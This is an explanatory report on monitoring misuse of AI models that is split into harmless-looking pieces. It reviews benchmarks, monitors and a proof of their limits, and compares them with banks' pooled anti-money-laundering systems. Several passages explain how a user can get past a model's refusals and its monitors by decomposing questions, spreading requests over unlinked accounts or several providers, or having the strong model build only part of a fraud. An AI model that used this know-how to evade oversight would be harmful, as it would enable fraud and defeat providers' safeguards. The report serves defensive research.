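Each question had to pass three filters. Several strong models with few restrictions had to agree on the answer, which suggests that the question has a definite answer. A safety-trained model had to refuse the question, so that there was a safeguard to get around. Weak models had to answer it wrongly in at least four of five attempts. About 1% of the candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions about biology, and the researchers made another 15 about cybersecurity. Agreement between models is an imperfect check because they can make the same mistake.

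The benchmark measures uplift as the attack's gain over the weak model alone. With GPT-5 as the strong model, splitting the biology questions raised the success rate to about 51%, although GPT-5 answered only 1.3% when asked directly. But adding GPT-5 gave no uplift to Qwen3-235B, a much better open-weight model than the small one in the main test. That fits the earlier argument that uplift shrinks as weak models improve, at least for questions of a fixed difficulty.

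The researchers then tested whether a detector could recognise the same attacks. This matters because a method may give the attacker a lot of uplift but be easy to catch, or go unnoticed but be useless. They measured detection by the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

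For single prompts, a standard safety classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. Training it on examples of the attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76, but it was still much worse at recognising the pieces than the jailbreaks.

#### Remembering the most suspicious prompts

The researchers next tested judging users instead of individual prompts. They kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from a history of 10 to 400, and had a language model read them together. Checking only the latest requests would be simplest, but ordinary use soon pushes the revealing ones out of view. Detection improved from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model as the reader, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one, perhaps because the small model was worse at connecting the prompts.

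False alarms remained a serious problem. In one test, only one in 1,000 of a harmful user's prompts was harmful. When the researchers set the detectors to catch 90% of the attacks, 0.3% of the flags from checking single prompts were correct. Keeping the most suspicious prompts raised this to 13.9%, which is a large improvement but still means that about six flags in seven were wrong. (The paper calls the remaining 86.1% a false positive rate, but it is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users who were flagged.)

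This defence assumes the provider can tell which requests come from the same user. The researchers point out that switching accounts takes an attacker time and money and may look unusual, and that providers could adopt identity checks like those banks use. Their later monitor does not need this assumption because it groups conversations by content.

### When a monitor should intervene

A monitor needs to catch an attack before the harm happens. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests whether monitors intervene at the right time. The benchmark, published in October, contains about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. In some, a user splits up a harmful project. In others, the agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in something like an email.

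Each harmful record has a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one record with 72 messages, the window opens at message 25, when the agent agrees to send deceptive emails, and closes at message 68, when it sends the stolen data to the attacker. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

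Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of benign records. Under that limit, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the split projects, but their first flag fell inside the window only 14% to 50% of the time. Timing depended heavily on what the monitor judged. A version that judged the intent of the whole conversation caught 95.6% of the split projects but was on time for only 16.6%. A version that read the same conversation but judged the agent's latest action caught 94.3% and was on time for 43.3%.

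Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues found that these often came at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. Early flags aren't necessarily failures, because a provider would rather stop a fraud before the first deceptive email is sent, but an honest user's conversation might look the same at that stage.

The benchmark also includes records in which the agent refuses the harmful request. On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the records in which the agent refused at the start of the window. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider looking for fallback routing might disagree, since a refused request may be the only evidence of what the user wants. It would make sense for the provider to note the refusal on the account without interrupting anything.

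These results come from artificial data. One language model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models also labelled the message where each window opened in the split projects. When two of them labelled the same 40 records, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them, so some of the timing errors may reflect uncertain labels.

A more basic problem with the harm window is that it may never open in output laundering. If the strong model builds only the portal, it never commits to anything harmful, so the provider's records contain no such window. The benchmark also tests each record separately. Pramod and colleagues argue that when someone divides a project between agents, a monitor should examine the agents' records together, and that the best agent to watch is the one that assigns the work. In output laundering, that agent may be running on the user's laptop, where the provider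 can't monitor it.

### The comparison with a bank's running totals

Like a bank that aggregates transactions, Brown and colleagues' monitor adds up small items and examines the total. Both use a lightweight filter to check everything, then a more intensive review of whatever it flags. The bank's reviewer is usually a person with days or weeks to look into the customer, while the monitor's language model has to decide before the user gets an answer.

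A bank adds up dollars, and their total doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, whereas suspicion scores are a model's estimates. Four scores of 0.4 add up to 1.6, but that total doesn't measure a definite quantity. It is useful only because a provider can test which totals tend to indicate an attack, and the provider may need to repeat the test whenever the scoring model or the traffic changes.

A list of what each user has obtained so far is closer to a running total. In *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), experts list the components of a harmful project in advance. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks which components they contain. The system combines the results from all of a user's sessions and flags the user once the components obtained make up a large enough share of some project.

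For the investment fraud, the list might include a portal, editable statements, a withdrawal notice and a phone script. If one session produces the portal, a second produces the script and a third produces another portal, the user has two of the four components. The total rises only when the user obtains a new component, so the second portal doesn't count, and neither do sessions about homework or recipes. A reviewer can also see exactly why the system flagged someone.

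Isak and Dressman compared this method with two others on 336 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. Judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. Showing the model a selection of 20 suspicious messages from all the user's sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Adding some memory across sessions therefore made much more difference than which of the two kinds was used. At least 94% of the flags were correct with every method, but the benign examples were general chatbot conversations and failed attacks. Honest brokers who need a portal, statements and a withdrawal notice would be a much harder test.

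Magnet also shares two weaknesses with bank monitoring. It finds only the kinds of project that someone has thought to describe, much as a bank's filter finds only the patterns it covers. And it adds up activity by user ID, so a project spread over several accounts becomes several smaller totals. Banks limit this second problem by checking who their customers are.

Grouping requests by content avoids the need to know the customer, but a cluster can contain requests from strangers, whereas a bank's total for John contains only John's deposits. The monitor might therefore refuse an honest broker's request partly because of what four other people asked for. The broker could not have known about those requests, and the provider could hardly explain the refusal without revealing them.

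Both approaches also require the provider to keep some information about earlier conversations. In Brown and colleagues' design, the second language model reads extracts from suspicious conversations, so the design would not work for customers with zero data retention.

The monitor can add up scores only for requests that one provider receives. If the fraudster sends the requests from accounts A, B and D to one company and those from C and E to another, the scores total 0.90 at the first and 0.80 at the second. Both totals are below 1.5, so neither company takes a second look unless they share information, such as fingerprints of suspicious prompts.

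## What a provider cannot infer from the requests it sees

Even if the investment fraudster sends all five requests to one company, the company can't be sure they came from one person, because five honest brokers might have asked for the same things. Sun and colleagues found that an adapted clustering monitor stopped no attacks in this situation, and they also prove that a perfect monitor would face the same problem.

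### Linkable groups and access coalitions

The proof distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they came from the same account or payment card. An access coalition is one person, or several people working together, who can combine the answers they receive. The provider can see the linkable groups but not the coalitions.

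A fraudster with three accounts that the provider cannot link is one access coalition but three linkable groups. A reseller relay with one account is a single linkable group, but its customers can be separate coalitions. A monitor that adds up evidence by account will underestimate the fraudster and may attribute one relay customer's requests to another.

### Two worlds with the same requests

Suppose a strong model receives requests from three accounts with no visible connection: one for editable account statements, one for a notice of delayed withdrawals and one for a sales phone script. A fraudster might control all three accounts and combine the answers into a fake investment firm. Or the accounts might belong to three honest businesses, each of which uses only its own answer. The requests have the same wording and timing in both cases.

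A monitor bases its decisions on the requests it receives, which are the same in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions in both. (This assumes that any random numbers it uses are also the same.) If it allows all three requests, the fraud goes ahead in the first world and nothing bad happens in the second. If it blocks one, it stops the fraud in the first world and turns away an honest business in the second. Blocking everything would prevent the fraud but wouldn't reveal which world was real.

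The two worlds may not be equally likely. A provider might know from past cases that this combination of requests usually comes from fraudsters, and refuse it, but it would then also refuse some honest people.

#### Why better analysis doesn't help

A more capable monitor could summarise the requests, compare their vectors, read the strong model's internal activity, or draft the answers and inspect them before release. Sun and colleagues prove that none of these methods would distinguish the two worlds, because the monitor derives everything from the requests, which are identical in both worlds. This follows from the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory which states that processing data cannot add information about its source.

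The proof concerns only who will combine the answers, so better analysis is still useful for other purposes. It can reveal that frauds often need a withdrawal notice, which a weak monitor might miss. A filter that inspects drafts can also remove harmful details before the user sees them.

### The trade-off between missed misuse and wrongful blocking

A provider that can't tell the worlds apart has to decide how many honest users it is willing to turn away. Sun and colleagues calculate the best result a monitor could achieve if it recognised exactly what each request would provide.

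Suppose the fraud needs all three items, and honest businesses make 40 requests for editable statements, 10 for withdrawal notices and 25 for phone scripts over the same period. Refusing every request for a withdrawal notice stops the fraud and turns away 10 honest requests, the fewest possible. A provider that will accept only five wrongful refusals on average can toss a coin to decide whether to apply this rule, and will stop the fraud half the time.

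If the misuser makes only one attempt at each item, the lowest success rate that the provider can guarantee is:

1 − B/D

The success rate is 1 − B/D, or zero if B is larger than D. B is the average number of innocent requests the provider is willing to block. D is the number it would have to block to stop every harmful project on its list. D is calculated by finding the item in each project that honest users request least often, then adding up the innocent requests for those items. In the example, the success rate is 1 − 5/10, or 50%.

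The formula assumes that the fraudster's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that item, so neither its wording nor the account it came from helps identify it. If honest requests regularly came from accounts the provider recognised, it could allow those accounts and be stricter with new ones, which would mean refusing far fewer honest requests.

### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested this limit with artificial cybersecurity programming tasks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Two commercial models had to refuse each task as a whole, a weaker local model had to be unable to complete it alone, and the strong model's answers to separate requests had to work when combined.

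The main dataset has 91 tasks, which together require 365 pieces of software. The researchers also generated 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces and checked that the answers passed the same software tests. They varied which request supplied the misuser's piece so that a monitor couldn't succeed just by recognising particular wording.

They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of these look-alike requests and 0.5% of unrelated ordinary ones. Under the first limit, even an ideal monitor could stop only about 6% of attempts if it protected every task equally. This follows from the formula, since 1% of the look-alike requests is about 114 and D is 1,998. The monitor would have to block 2.23% of the look-alike requests to stop a quarter of the tasks, starting with those that need the pieces requested least often, and 17.54% to stop them all.

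Those figures apply when honest users and misusers both use accounts the provider doesn't recognise. When the honest requests for each piece came from an account the provider recognised, the loss from stopping every task was only about 0.8%.

The researchers then compared ten policies, including no defence. The table shows results for the 21 tasks they reserved for the main evaluation, with one attempt per piece. The last row shows an eleventh, hypothetical policy for comparison.

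| Policy | Misuse that succeeds | Look-alike requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within both limits | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Perfect recognition of pieces, added up across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The third policy turns away many honest users because it adds together pieces that went to unrelated users. The fourth avoids this, but no provider could run it using only the requests it sees.

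The main difficulty was choosing which of the relevant requests to block, rather than recognising them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, five of the eight practical monitors scored about 0.97 to 0.99 at separating requests for the pieces from ordinary traffic. But across about 1,400 settings that the researchers tried on unfamiliar tasks, the typical monitor blocked the misuser's requests only 1.03 times as often as the look-alike ones. The best practical monitor in the table cut misuse to 2.5% on those tasks, but it blocked 64.7% of the look-alike requests.

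In a separate check of whether the test could detect a successful defence, two simple monitors stopped most or all misuse within the limits. Repeated attempts weakened these monitors and the other defences further, and no policy both met the limits and reliably stopped misuse.

#### How much weight the test can bear

The proof is stronger evidence than the monitors' scores. Every monitor that used a general-purpose language model as its judge used the same small one, because a larger one cost too much. Those monitors also read only the first 400 characters of each request, which in nearly every innocent request contained background text instead of the actual request. The adapted clustering monitor ended up with a setting that blocked nothing, so its result is weak evidence of how Brown and colleagues' original would perform. Better monitors might come closer to the ideal one, but under the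 proof's assumptions none can outperform it.

Whether 1% is the right limit depends on the subject. In one simulation, only about 0.06% of innocent requests asked for any of the pieces. Blocking a quarter of those would affect roughly 155 in every million innocent requests. A provider might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but almost everyone refused would have a legitimate need, as security teams do.

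### How realistic the assumptions are

The limit applies fully only when nothing links the misuser's accounts, and real misusers often leave links. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported used more than 3,500 accounts, which the company could connect because they all used one fixed prompt (Khilar, 2026, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*). The theory also assumes new accounts are free, whereas a real misuser may have to pay for each one.

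Another assumption that favours the provider is that the ideal monitor has a complete list of harmful projects and the pieces each one needs. No real provider has such a list. The formula also assumes that each piece belongs to only one project. When Sun and colleagues let projects share 80% of their pieces, stopping every project required refusing 13.41% of look-alike requests instead of 17.54%, because one refusal could disrupt several projects.

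The list includes only tasks where the strong model supplies every essential piece, so it leaves out much output laundering, such as a fraud where the strong model builds only the customer portal.

### Why clustering still catches some misuse

These results seem to conflict with the success of Brown and colleagues' monitor and of TwinGate, an earlier system by Sun and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the innocent traffic used in the tests. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and web-browsing sessions, and TwinGate was tested on general collections of chatbot and programming prompts. Requests that together served a harmful project were unusual in that traffic. In the later test, honest users made exactly the same individual requests. TwinGate settings that met the 1% limit on look-alike requests in that test blocked 43–63% of ordinary traffic.

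Khilar independently reached a similar conclusion in a study of groups of accounts that copy a model's abilities. Khilar developed monitors using a million real chatbot messages, then tested them once on 17 later weeks of traffic. The monitors caught simple campaigns spread over 50 accounts in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the earlier data, monitors that judged one account at a time had caught almost none. But the new monitors caught none of the campaigns that Khilar built from randomly chosen prompts by real users.

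Innocent users also coordinate. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may run one script from several accounts. A provider can spot a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, no monitor can detect the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. For example, if such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1%, a monitor can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks.

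In one of Khilar's tests, the detection rates came close to what the two-worlds argument implies. Simulated innocent teams that evaluated a model from three or ten accounts triggered one monitor in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as actual copying did.

Clustering is therefore likely to work best when a harmful project needs things that few honest people request together, and worst for something like a web portal. The share of misuse in the traffic also matters, as it did for Brown and colleagues' monitor. Khilar's campaigns made up 14–50% of the accounts in each comparison, far more than on a real service. No monitor was workable when the share was 2.5% or lower.

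### Evidence that escapes the limit

The proof covers only what a provider can work out from requests and the links it already has. A provider could do better with independent evidence about which accounts belong together, or with controls on what each person can obtain.

#### Verified identity

If the fraudster had to prove their identity for every account, the three linkable groups would become one. Monitors such as Magnet, which Isak and Dressman designed for people who use a single account, could then add up the fraudster's activity across accounts. Pramod and colleagues found that seeing earlier messages helps monitors detect split projects. On all nine models they tested both ways, monitors that read the accumulated conversation scored 0.03–0.09 higher than those that read one message at a time, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale.

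Identity checks are far from universal. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing government photo ID checks for "a few use cases". According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said a policy change in July affected only a small subset of users with flagged accounts. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's tie requests to a customer account and keep logs, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, distinguishes this from the full customer checks that regulators require of banks.

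Verifying identity links accounts to people, but it doesn't show which people are working together. Three verified people who pool their answers would still look like strangers, and a reseller that relays requests would still hide its customers.

#### Costly new accounts

A provider can also make it harder to start again. According to *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, one identity document can verify only one organisation for OpenAI's API every 90 days. Someone who wanted five verified organisations would need five documents, or one document and about a year. That might deter a small-time fraudster, but probably not a well-funded group.

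A provider can limit use without learning who the user is. *STAR* (2026) describes a system that caps how often each registered user can access a service without letting the service tell which requests came from the same person. If the cap is 20 requests a day and a misuser has five registrations, they can make at most 100 requests a day. This restricts repeated attempts while protecting privacy, but because requests are deliberately kept unlinked, the provider still couldn't tell the two worlds apart.

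#### Authorised access for sensitive work

For some subjects, a provider can refuse sensitive requests by default but make exceptions for vetted professionals, so it turns away fewer honest users. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better access to AI, suggests requiring an application, checks on the organisation and sometimes its staff, and secure logins. It suggests that users of the riskiest models might also have to work at secured terminals.

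OpenAI already runs a programme of this kind for cybersecurity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants go through a government ID check. Individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form for organisations that asking for identification and a professional reason won't prevent all misuse. Such a programme is practical for building attacks on software but not for web design, where almost everyone would need approval.

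#### Evidence of how people use the outputs

The two worlds differ in what happens to the answers, so the most direct way to tell them apart is to find evidence of how the answers were used. A victim's complaint might show that the statements, the withdrawal notice and the phone script all belong to the same fake firm. If a user assembles the pieces with tools that the provider runs, the provider may also be able to see the finished project.

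A complaint usually comes too late to prevent the first harm, but it can help investigators find other accounts. Khilar started with 30% of a campaign's accounts and identified 96–100% of the campaign by comparing their behaviour with that of other accounts. The conditions were favourable because the method was given the number of accounts to look for.

A provider can also gather new evidence by intervening. Khilar simulated slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether other accounts took over the work. The test caught every campaign that moved its work elsewhere, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82–98% of the time. The test took about three months and would slow the service for any innocent users in the group.

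Only the last of these four kinds of evidence is likely to expose a fraudster who uses one account under their real name and asks the strong model only for the portal.

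## What banks detect when they pool information

An AI company that can't tell who is combining its answers may need evidence from another company. Banks have the same problem when a money launderer uses accounts at several of them. Some banks now warn each other about suspicious customers, and central banks have tested what computers could detect by analysing payments from many banks together.

Suppose the investment fraudster wants to move $27,000 of victims' money out of an account at Bank A. Three money mules, at Banks B, C and D, receive $9,000 each. Each keeps $300 and sends $8,700 to the same account at Bank E, a simple form of layering. Bank B sees a customer receive a payment and send most of it on, as someone might after selling a car to pay off a debt. Anyone with all five banks' records could see the money split three ways and come back together.

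### Project Aurora

*Project Aurora* (2023), from the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), tested how much this wider view helps. The BIS is owned by central banks, and its Innovation Hub develops and tests financial technology.

Real payment records from many banks are hard to obtain, so the researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries. They began with a map of relationships, such as who works for whom and who shops where, then generated payments to match and compared the results with real statistics. Each record held only basic details, including the payer, recipient, amount, time and payment method.

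The researchers also planted laundering schemes in the data, so they knew exactly which accounts were laundering money. In the layering schemes, money left one account, spread through several layers of other accounts and converged on a final one. The total shrank a little at each step to represent the mules' pay. Other schemes started with structured cash deposits. No scheme lasted more than 14 days.

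#### How a network model uses links between accounts

The study compared a set of conventional rules with four machine-learning models. One was a graph neural network, which works roughly like this:

1. It starts with a list of numbers for each account, such as how many different people the account deals with and how quickly money leaves it.
2. It combines each account's numbers with those of the accounts it exchanges money with.
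3. It repeats the second step, so that each account's numbers also reflect accounts two transfers away.
4. It turns the final numbers into a suspicion score.

During training, a program compares the scores with the correct labels and adjusts how much each number counts.

In the fraudster's scheme, the account at Bank E looks fairly ordinary at first, with three incoming payments. After one round of combining, its numbers also reflect that the three accounts that paid it passed on nearly everything they received. After two rounds, they also reflect the account at Bank A that paid all three. If Bank E ran the same model on only its own records, it would have very little information about the mules' accounts to combine.

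#### What the wider view added

The researchers tested each method on one bank's transactions, one country's, and all six countries' together. Rules applied to a single bank's data caught at most 25% of the launderers. The graph neural network using data from all six countries caught about 80%.

This comparison changes both the method of analysis and the amount of data it covers. Machine-learning models using only one bank's data caught more than 50% of launderers, over twice as many as the rules did. Better analysis therefore accounts for at least nearly half of the 55-point improvement, and pooling added at most about 30 points. Two of the simpler models improved only slightly with pooled data, partly because the researchers had not tuned each model separately, while the graph neural network is designed to use the extra links.

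False positives fell too. Most of the models that learned from labelled examples produced about 40% fewer than the rules inside one bank when they used one bank's data, and about 75% fewer with a national view. Some improved further with the cross-border view. This could matter to banks as much as catching more launderers, because most of their alerts lead nowhere. More context can make an innocent customer look less suspicious. Bank B might worry less about a customer who passes on $8,700 if it learned that the recipient is a builder whom hundreds of other people also pay.

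The percentage of launderers caught also doesn't measure how much of each scheme a bank can see. A single bank or country might identify a few of the accounts involved without discovering how they are connected. With the cross-border view, the model could trace much more of the network. For example, an investigator might find one mule using only Bank B's records, but might find the account that paid all three with access to the whole network.

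#### How far artificial data can be trusted

Real banks know only about the launderers they have caught, so a model trained on past cases may find similar ones and miss the rest. Aurora trained its models on planted schemes and tested them on schemes built to the same designs. The study also assumed that launderers' methods don't change and that every institution keeps complete records in the same format.

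The 80% figure is good evidence that links between banks contain useful information, but it doesn't predict how many real launderers such a system would catch. The researchers called for large trials with real data, run alongside banks' existing systems. The BIS Innovation Hub's web page *Project Aurora*, last updated in July 2025, announced a second phase with real-world tests but gave no results from such tests.

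### Analysing data without revealing it

A shared database of everyone's payments would expose a lot of private information and attract criminals who wanted to steal or corrupt it. Aurora tested three techniques that let organisations analyse data together while hiding some or all of it from each other.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, Bank B hides a payment of $9,000 by adding a secret number, 41,000, and sends 50,000 to a central computer. Bank C hides a $9,000 payment by adding 13,000 and sends 22,000. The computer adds the two to get 72,000, without revealing either payment. Someone who knows that the secret numbers total 54,000 can subtract that to get the sum of the payments, $18,000. Real systems use much more complicated mathematics that also handles multiplication, so in principle a computer could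 run a machine-learning model entirely on encrypted payments.

In Aurora, the researchers tried to encrypt all the transaction data this way, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even on a system with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The test covered only 155,250 people and businesses, far fewer than most countries have. The technology is improving quickly, so this 2023 result may already understate what is possible.

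In local differential privacy, each bank adds random noise to its own records before sharing them. The noise obscures individual records but largely cancels out when many records are averaged. If the typical error is $500 per payment, the average of 10,000 payments will typically be off by only about $5. But small details of individual payments disappear. In the fraudster's scheme, the noise could easily hide the $300 that each mule keeps.

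Federated learning trains a shared model without the banks sharing their payment records. Each bank trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server. The server combines them into an improved model and sends it back. If training at one bank sets the weight for "money leaves within a day" to 0.6 and training at another sets it to 0.8, the shared model might use 0.7. Each bank benefits from the others' data but still applies the model only to its own records.

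#### Four ways to combine the techniques

After full encryption failed, the researchers used homomorphic encryption only for personal details such as account identifiers, and added noise to payment information. They tested this combination and federated learning in four arrangements. The table shows the best model's results in each, with one bank's rules as the baseline for false positives.

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
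|---|---|---|
| One bank's rules, no sharing | up to 25% | baseline |
| Protected data pooled within each country | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Protected data pooled across borders | about 75% | 80% |
| National pools, plus federated learning between countries | about 70% | over 75% |
| Federated learning only | slightly under 70% | 40% |

Protecting the data seems to have cost little accuracy. The cross-border pool found about 75% of launderers, compared with about 80% when the researchers used unprotected data. (The BIS Innovation Hub also describes national pools plus federated learning as finding "almost twice as many" launderers as the rules, which doesn't fit 70% against 25%, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

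Federated learning by itself found more launderers than the national pools, but it revealed less of each network, because a better model doesn't let Bank B see what happened to the money at Bank E. It also reduced false positives by only 40%, about the same as machine learning inside a single bank.

None of the techniques guarantees privacy. Someone who obtains the decryption key can identify the people in encrypted data, and someone with outside information might identify people despite the noise. In federated learning, an attacker might reconstruct some original records from the changes that banks send. The researchers therefore warn that encrypted data are not necessarily anonymous, and say lawmakers need to clarify how privacy law applies to such data.

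### A smaller gain from payment-system data

A company that runs a payment system handles transfers between many banks, so it can look for networks without asking the banks to pool their records. *Project Hertha*, a later study by the BIS Innovation Hub with the Bank of England, tested how much this would add to what the banks can find by themselves.

The data were again artificial but far more extensive, with 308 million transactions over a year involving 1.8 million accounts at eight simulated banks. A model trained on anonymised records from real customers generated the ordinary payments, and the researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types designed with expert advice. About 1% of accounts were involved in laundering.

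Each simulated bank had its own customers' details and records of all their activity, including cash. The payment system had records of transfers between all the banks, but these showed only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, with codes in place of customers' names. Each method flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest scores.

| Laundering schemes | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using payment-system scores |
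|---|---|---|---|
| Types in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The combination found 12% more illicit accounts than the banks alone, and for new types of scheme the improvement was 26%. In a group of 100,000 customers with 1,000 launderers, each method would flag 1,000 accounts. The banks alone would catch about 440 launderers and the combination about 490, so the combination would wrongly flag about 50 fewer innocent customers.

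This gain is much smaller than Aurora's headline result, largely because Hertha's banks already used a good machine-learning model, while Aurora's baseline was a set of simple rules. Hertha also covered only one country, and the payment system sent the banks risk scores instead of giving them each other's data. For a bank that already has modern detection software, Hertha is probably the better guide to what a supplementary warning service would add.

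When banks relied on the payment system's scores instead of their own, overall performance was about 10% worse. They did best when they fed the scores into their own models, which could use past investigations to learn when the scores were useful. Payment-system data helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks, but was much less useful for schemes with few accounts or a mixture of cash and transfers, because part of the activity took place outside the system.

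The payment system also needed examples of confirmed laundering. A model trained on past cases, using only the payment system's own data, found 39% of illicit accounts. A model that looked for unusual activity without such examples found 6%, and more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. A real payment system would therefore depend on banks to report what their investigations found.

The results also depended heavily on how many accounts the payment system flagged. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. At the widest setting, it found 51% of illicit accounts, but 73% of the flags were wrong. An operator could choose the narrow setting if banks had few investigators, but that setting would miss most launderers.

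### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Real arrangements tend to share much less information than the experiments did. In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large commercial banks can exchange information about suspicious customers. MAS (2024) told parliament that COSMIC targets criminals who open or control accounts at several banks and take advantage of each bank seeing only its own accounts.

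Participation is voluntary, and the platform initially covers only three risks in business banking: the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance, and payments that support the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A bank can share information about a customer only if the customer shows several warning signs and reaches a set threshold, according to Rahmat Lim's *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing* (2024), a law firm's summary. MAS tells the banks privately what the signs and thresholds are, so it is harder for a criminal to stay just below them than below the $10,000 cash limit.

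A bank can use COSMIC to ask another bank about a customer, send another bank information without being asked, or put the customer on a watchlist that alerts all the participants. If the mules in the earlier example were shell companies, Bank B could ask Bank E about the company that received the $8,700 and might learn that two other companies had made identical payments.

The law is also meant to protect customers from mistakes. Banks should check that the information they share is accurate and give customers a chance to explain their behaviour. According to The Edge Singapore, a bank shouldn't close an account solely because of information from COSMIC, even if another bank has put the customer on the watchlist. MAS and the government office that analyses suspicious transaction reports can see the shared information, but banks can pass it to other parties only in limited circumstances, such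 as under a court order.

#### What COSMIC has achieved

In its first year, COSMIC led banks to close over 1,150 suspicious accounts and helped to detect two suspicious networks (Sun, 2026, *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*, Straits Times). Fintech News Singapore reported, without giving figures, that by August 2026 banks had filed additional suspicious transaction reports and closed a "significant number" of accounts.

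The two networks are the more relevant result, because COSMIC exists to find connections that a single bank would miss. The number of closed accounts shows that banks acted on shared information, but not how many customers were criminals or how many accounts the banks would have closed anyway. There is also no figure for the launderers COSMIC missed, so its detection rate is unknown. Claims that it makes the financial system safer are plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

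The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that Singapore expand COSMIC. MAS plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years. It says it will weigh the expansion against the risk of "undue de-risking", in which banks drop customers unnecessarily to avoid trouble. The rule against relying only on shared information should help, but the published results don't show how many customers kept their accounts by explaining themselves.

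#### Sharing during an investigation

Singapore also has a partnership in which the authorities share details of particular cases with banks, which then search their own records for new leads. FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026) describes a case that began in 2019, when one bank told the police that a company seemed to be reporting shipments that didn't exist. The police and several banks exchanged information, and other lenders filed reports about the same company. In 2023, a court convicted the company's former chief financial officer, who received a 20-year sentence for deceiving 16 financial institutions out of more than $469 million.

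This is stronger evidence of a real outcome than a count of closed accounts, although it is one case that the authorities chose to present. One bank became suspicious before the sharing began, so the example doesn't show that pooling discovered the fraud. The other banks' information helped the police establish the fraud's size and build a case.

### Sharing rules in the United States and the European Union

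In the United States, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets banks and some other financial businesses voluntarily share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. A bank must register with FinCEN and check that the other business has registered too. It must keep the information confidential and use it only for permitted purposes, such as reporting suspicious activity or deciding whether to keep an account open. If it follows the rules, the law protects it from being sued for sharing. It can't reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but it can discuss the underlying transactions.

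In the simplest case, Bank B becomes suspicious of its customer and asks Bank E what happened to the $8,700, much like a request on COSMIC. If all three mules look ordinary to their own banks, no one may ever make the request. Aurora didn't need anyone to be suspicious beforehand, because a model searched everyone's payments. Measuring how much section 314(b) helps would require estimating how many cases banks would have missed without it, which can't be done by counting the participants or the reports they file.

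The European Union's 2024 Anti-Money Laundering Regulation allows banks and other regulated businesses to form partnerships for sharing information. Its rules, which apply from July 2027, focus on higher-risk customers and permit sharing only when it is strictly necessary for the members' duties under anti-money-laundering law. Members must notify their supervisors and assess privacy risks before they start. As in Singapore, a bank must make its own assessment before it acts on another member's information. The rules don't apply yet, so there are no results to show whether these partnerships will find more laundering.

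## What monitoring across AI providers could catch

Cross-provider monitoring detects misuse by combining information held by two or more AI providers, which could pool it much as banks do. When the investment fraudster split five requests between two companies, neither company's suspicion scores reached the 1.5 needed for a closer look. If the companies had pooled their scores, the four highest would have totaled 1.60.

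To catch misuse that is split across their models, AI providers need a reason to connect the accounts involved. The link could be in the customer's details, such as a payment card, or in the requests, such as similar wording. Most of the evidence on how well connecting accounts works comes from companies' investigations and from a system designed for use inside one organisation.

### Signals that providers could share

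#### Identities and payment details

If the fraudster used the same passport to verify every account, the two companies could discover that one person holds all five without exchanging passport numbers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that businesses identify each of their users to OpenAI with a hash of the username or email address, a code that is easy to compute from the text but hard to reverse. Two providers that computed such codes the same way could look for matches. The codes aren't fully anonymous, because anyone with a list of email addresses can compute the code for each one and compare. Many users would also have no code, since OpenAI recommends the codes but doesn't require them.

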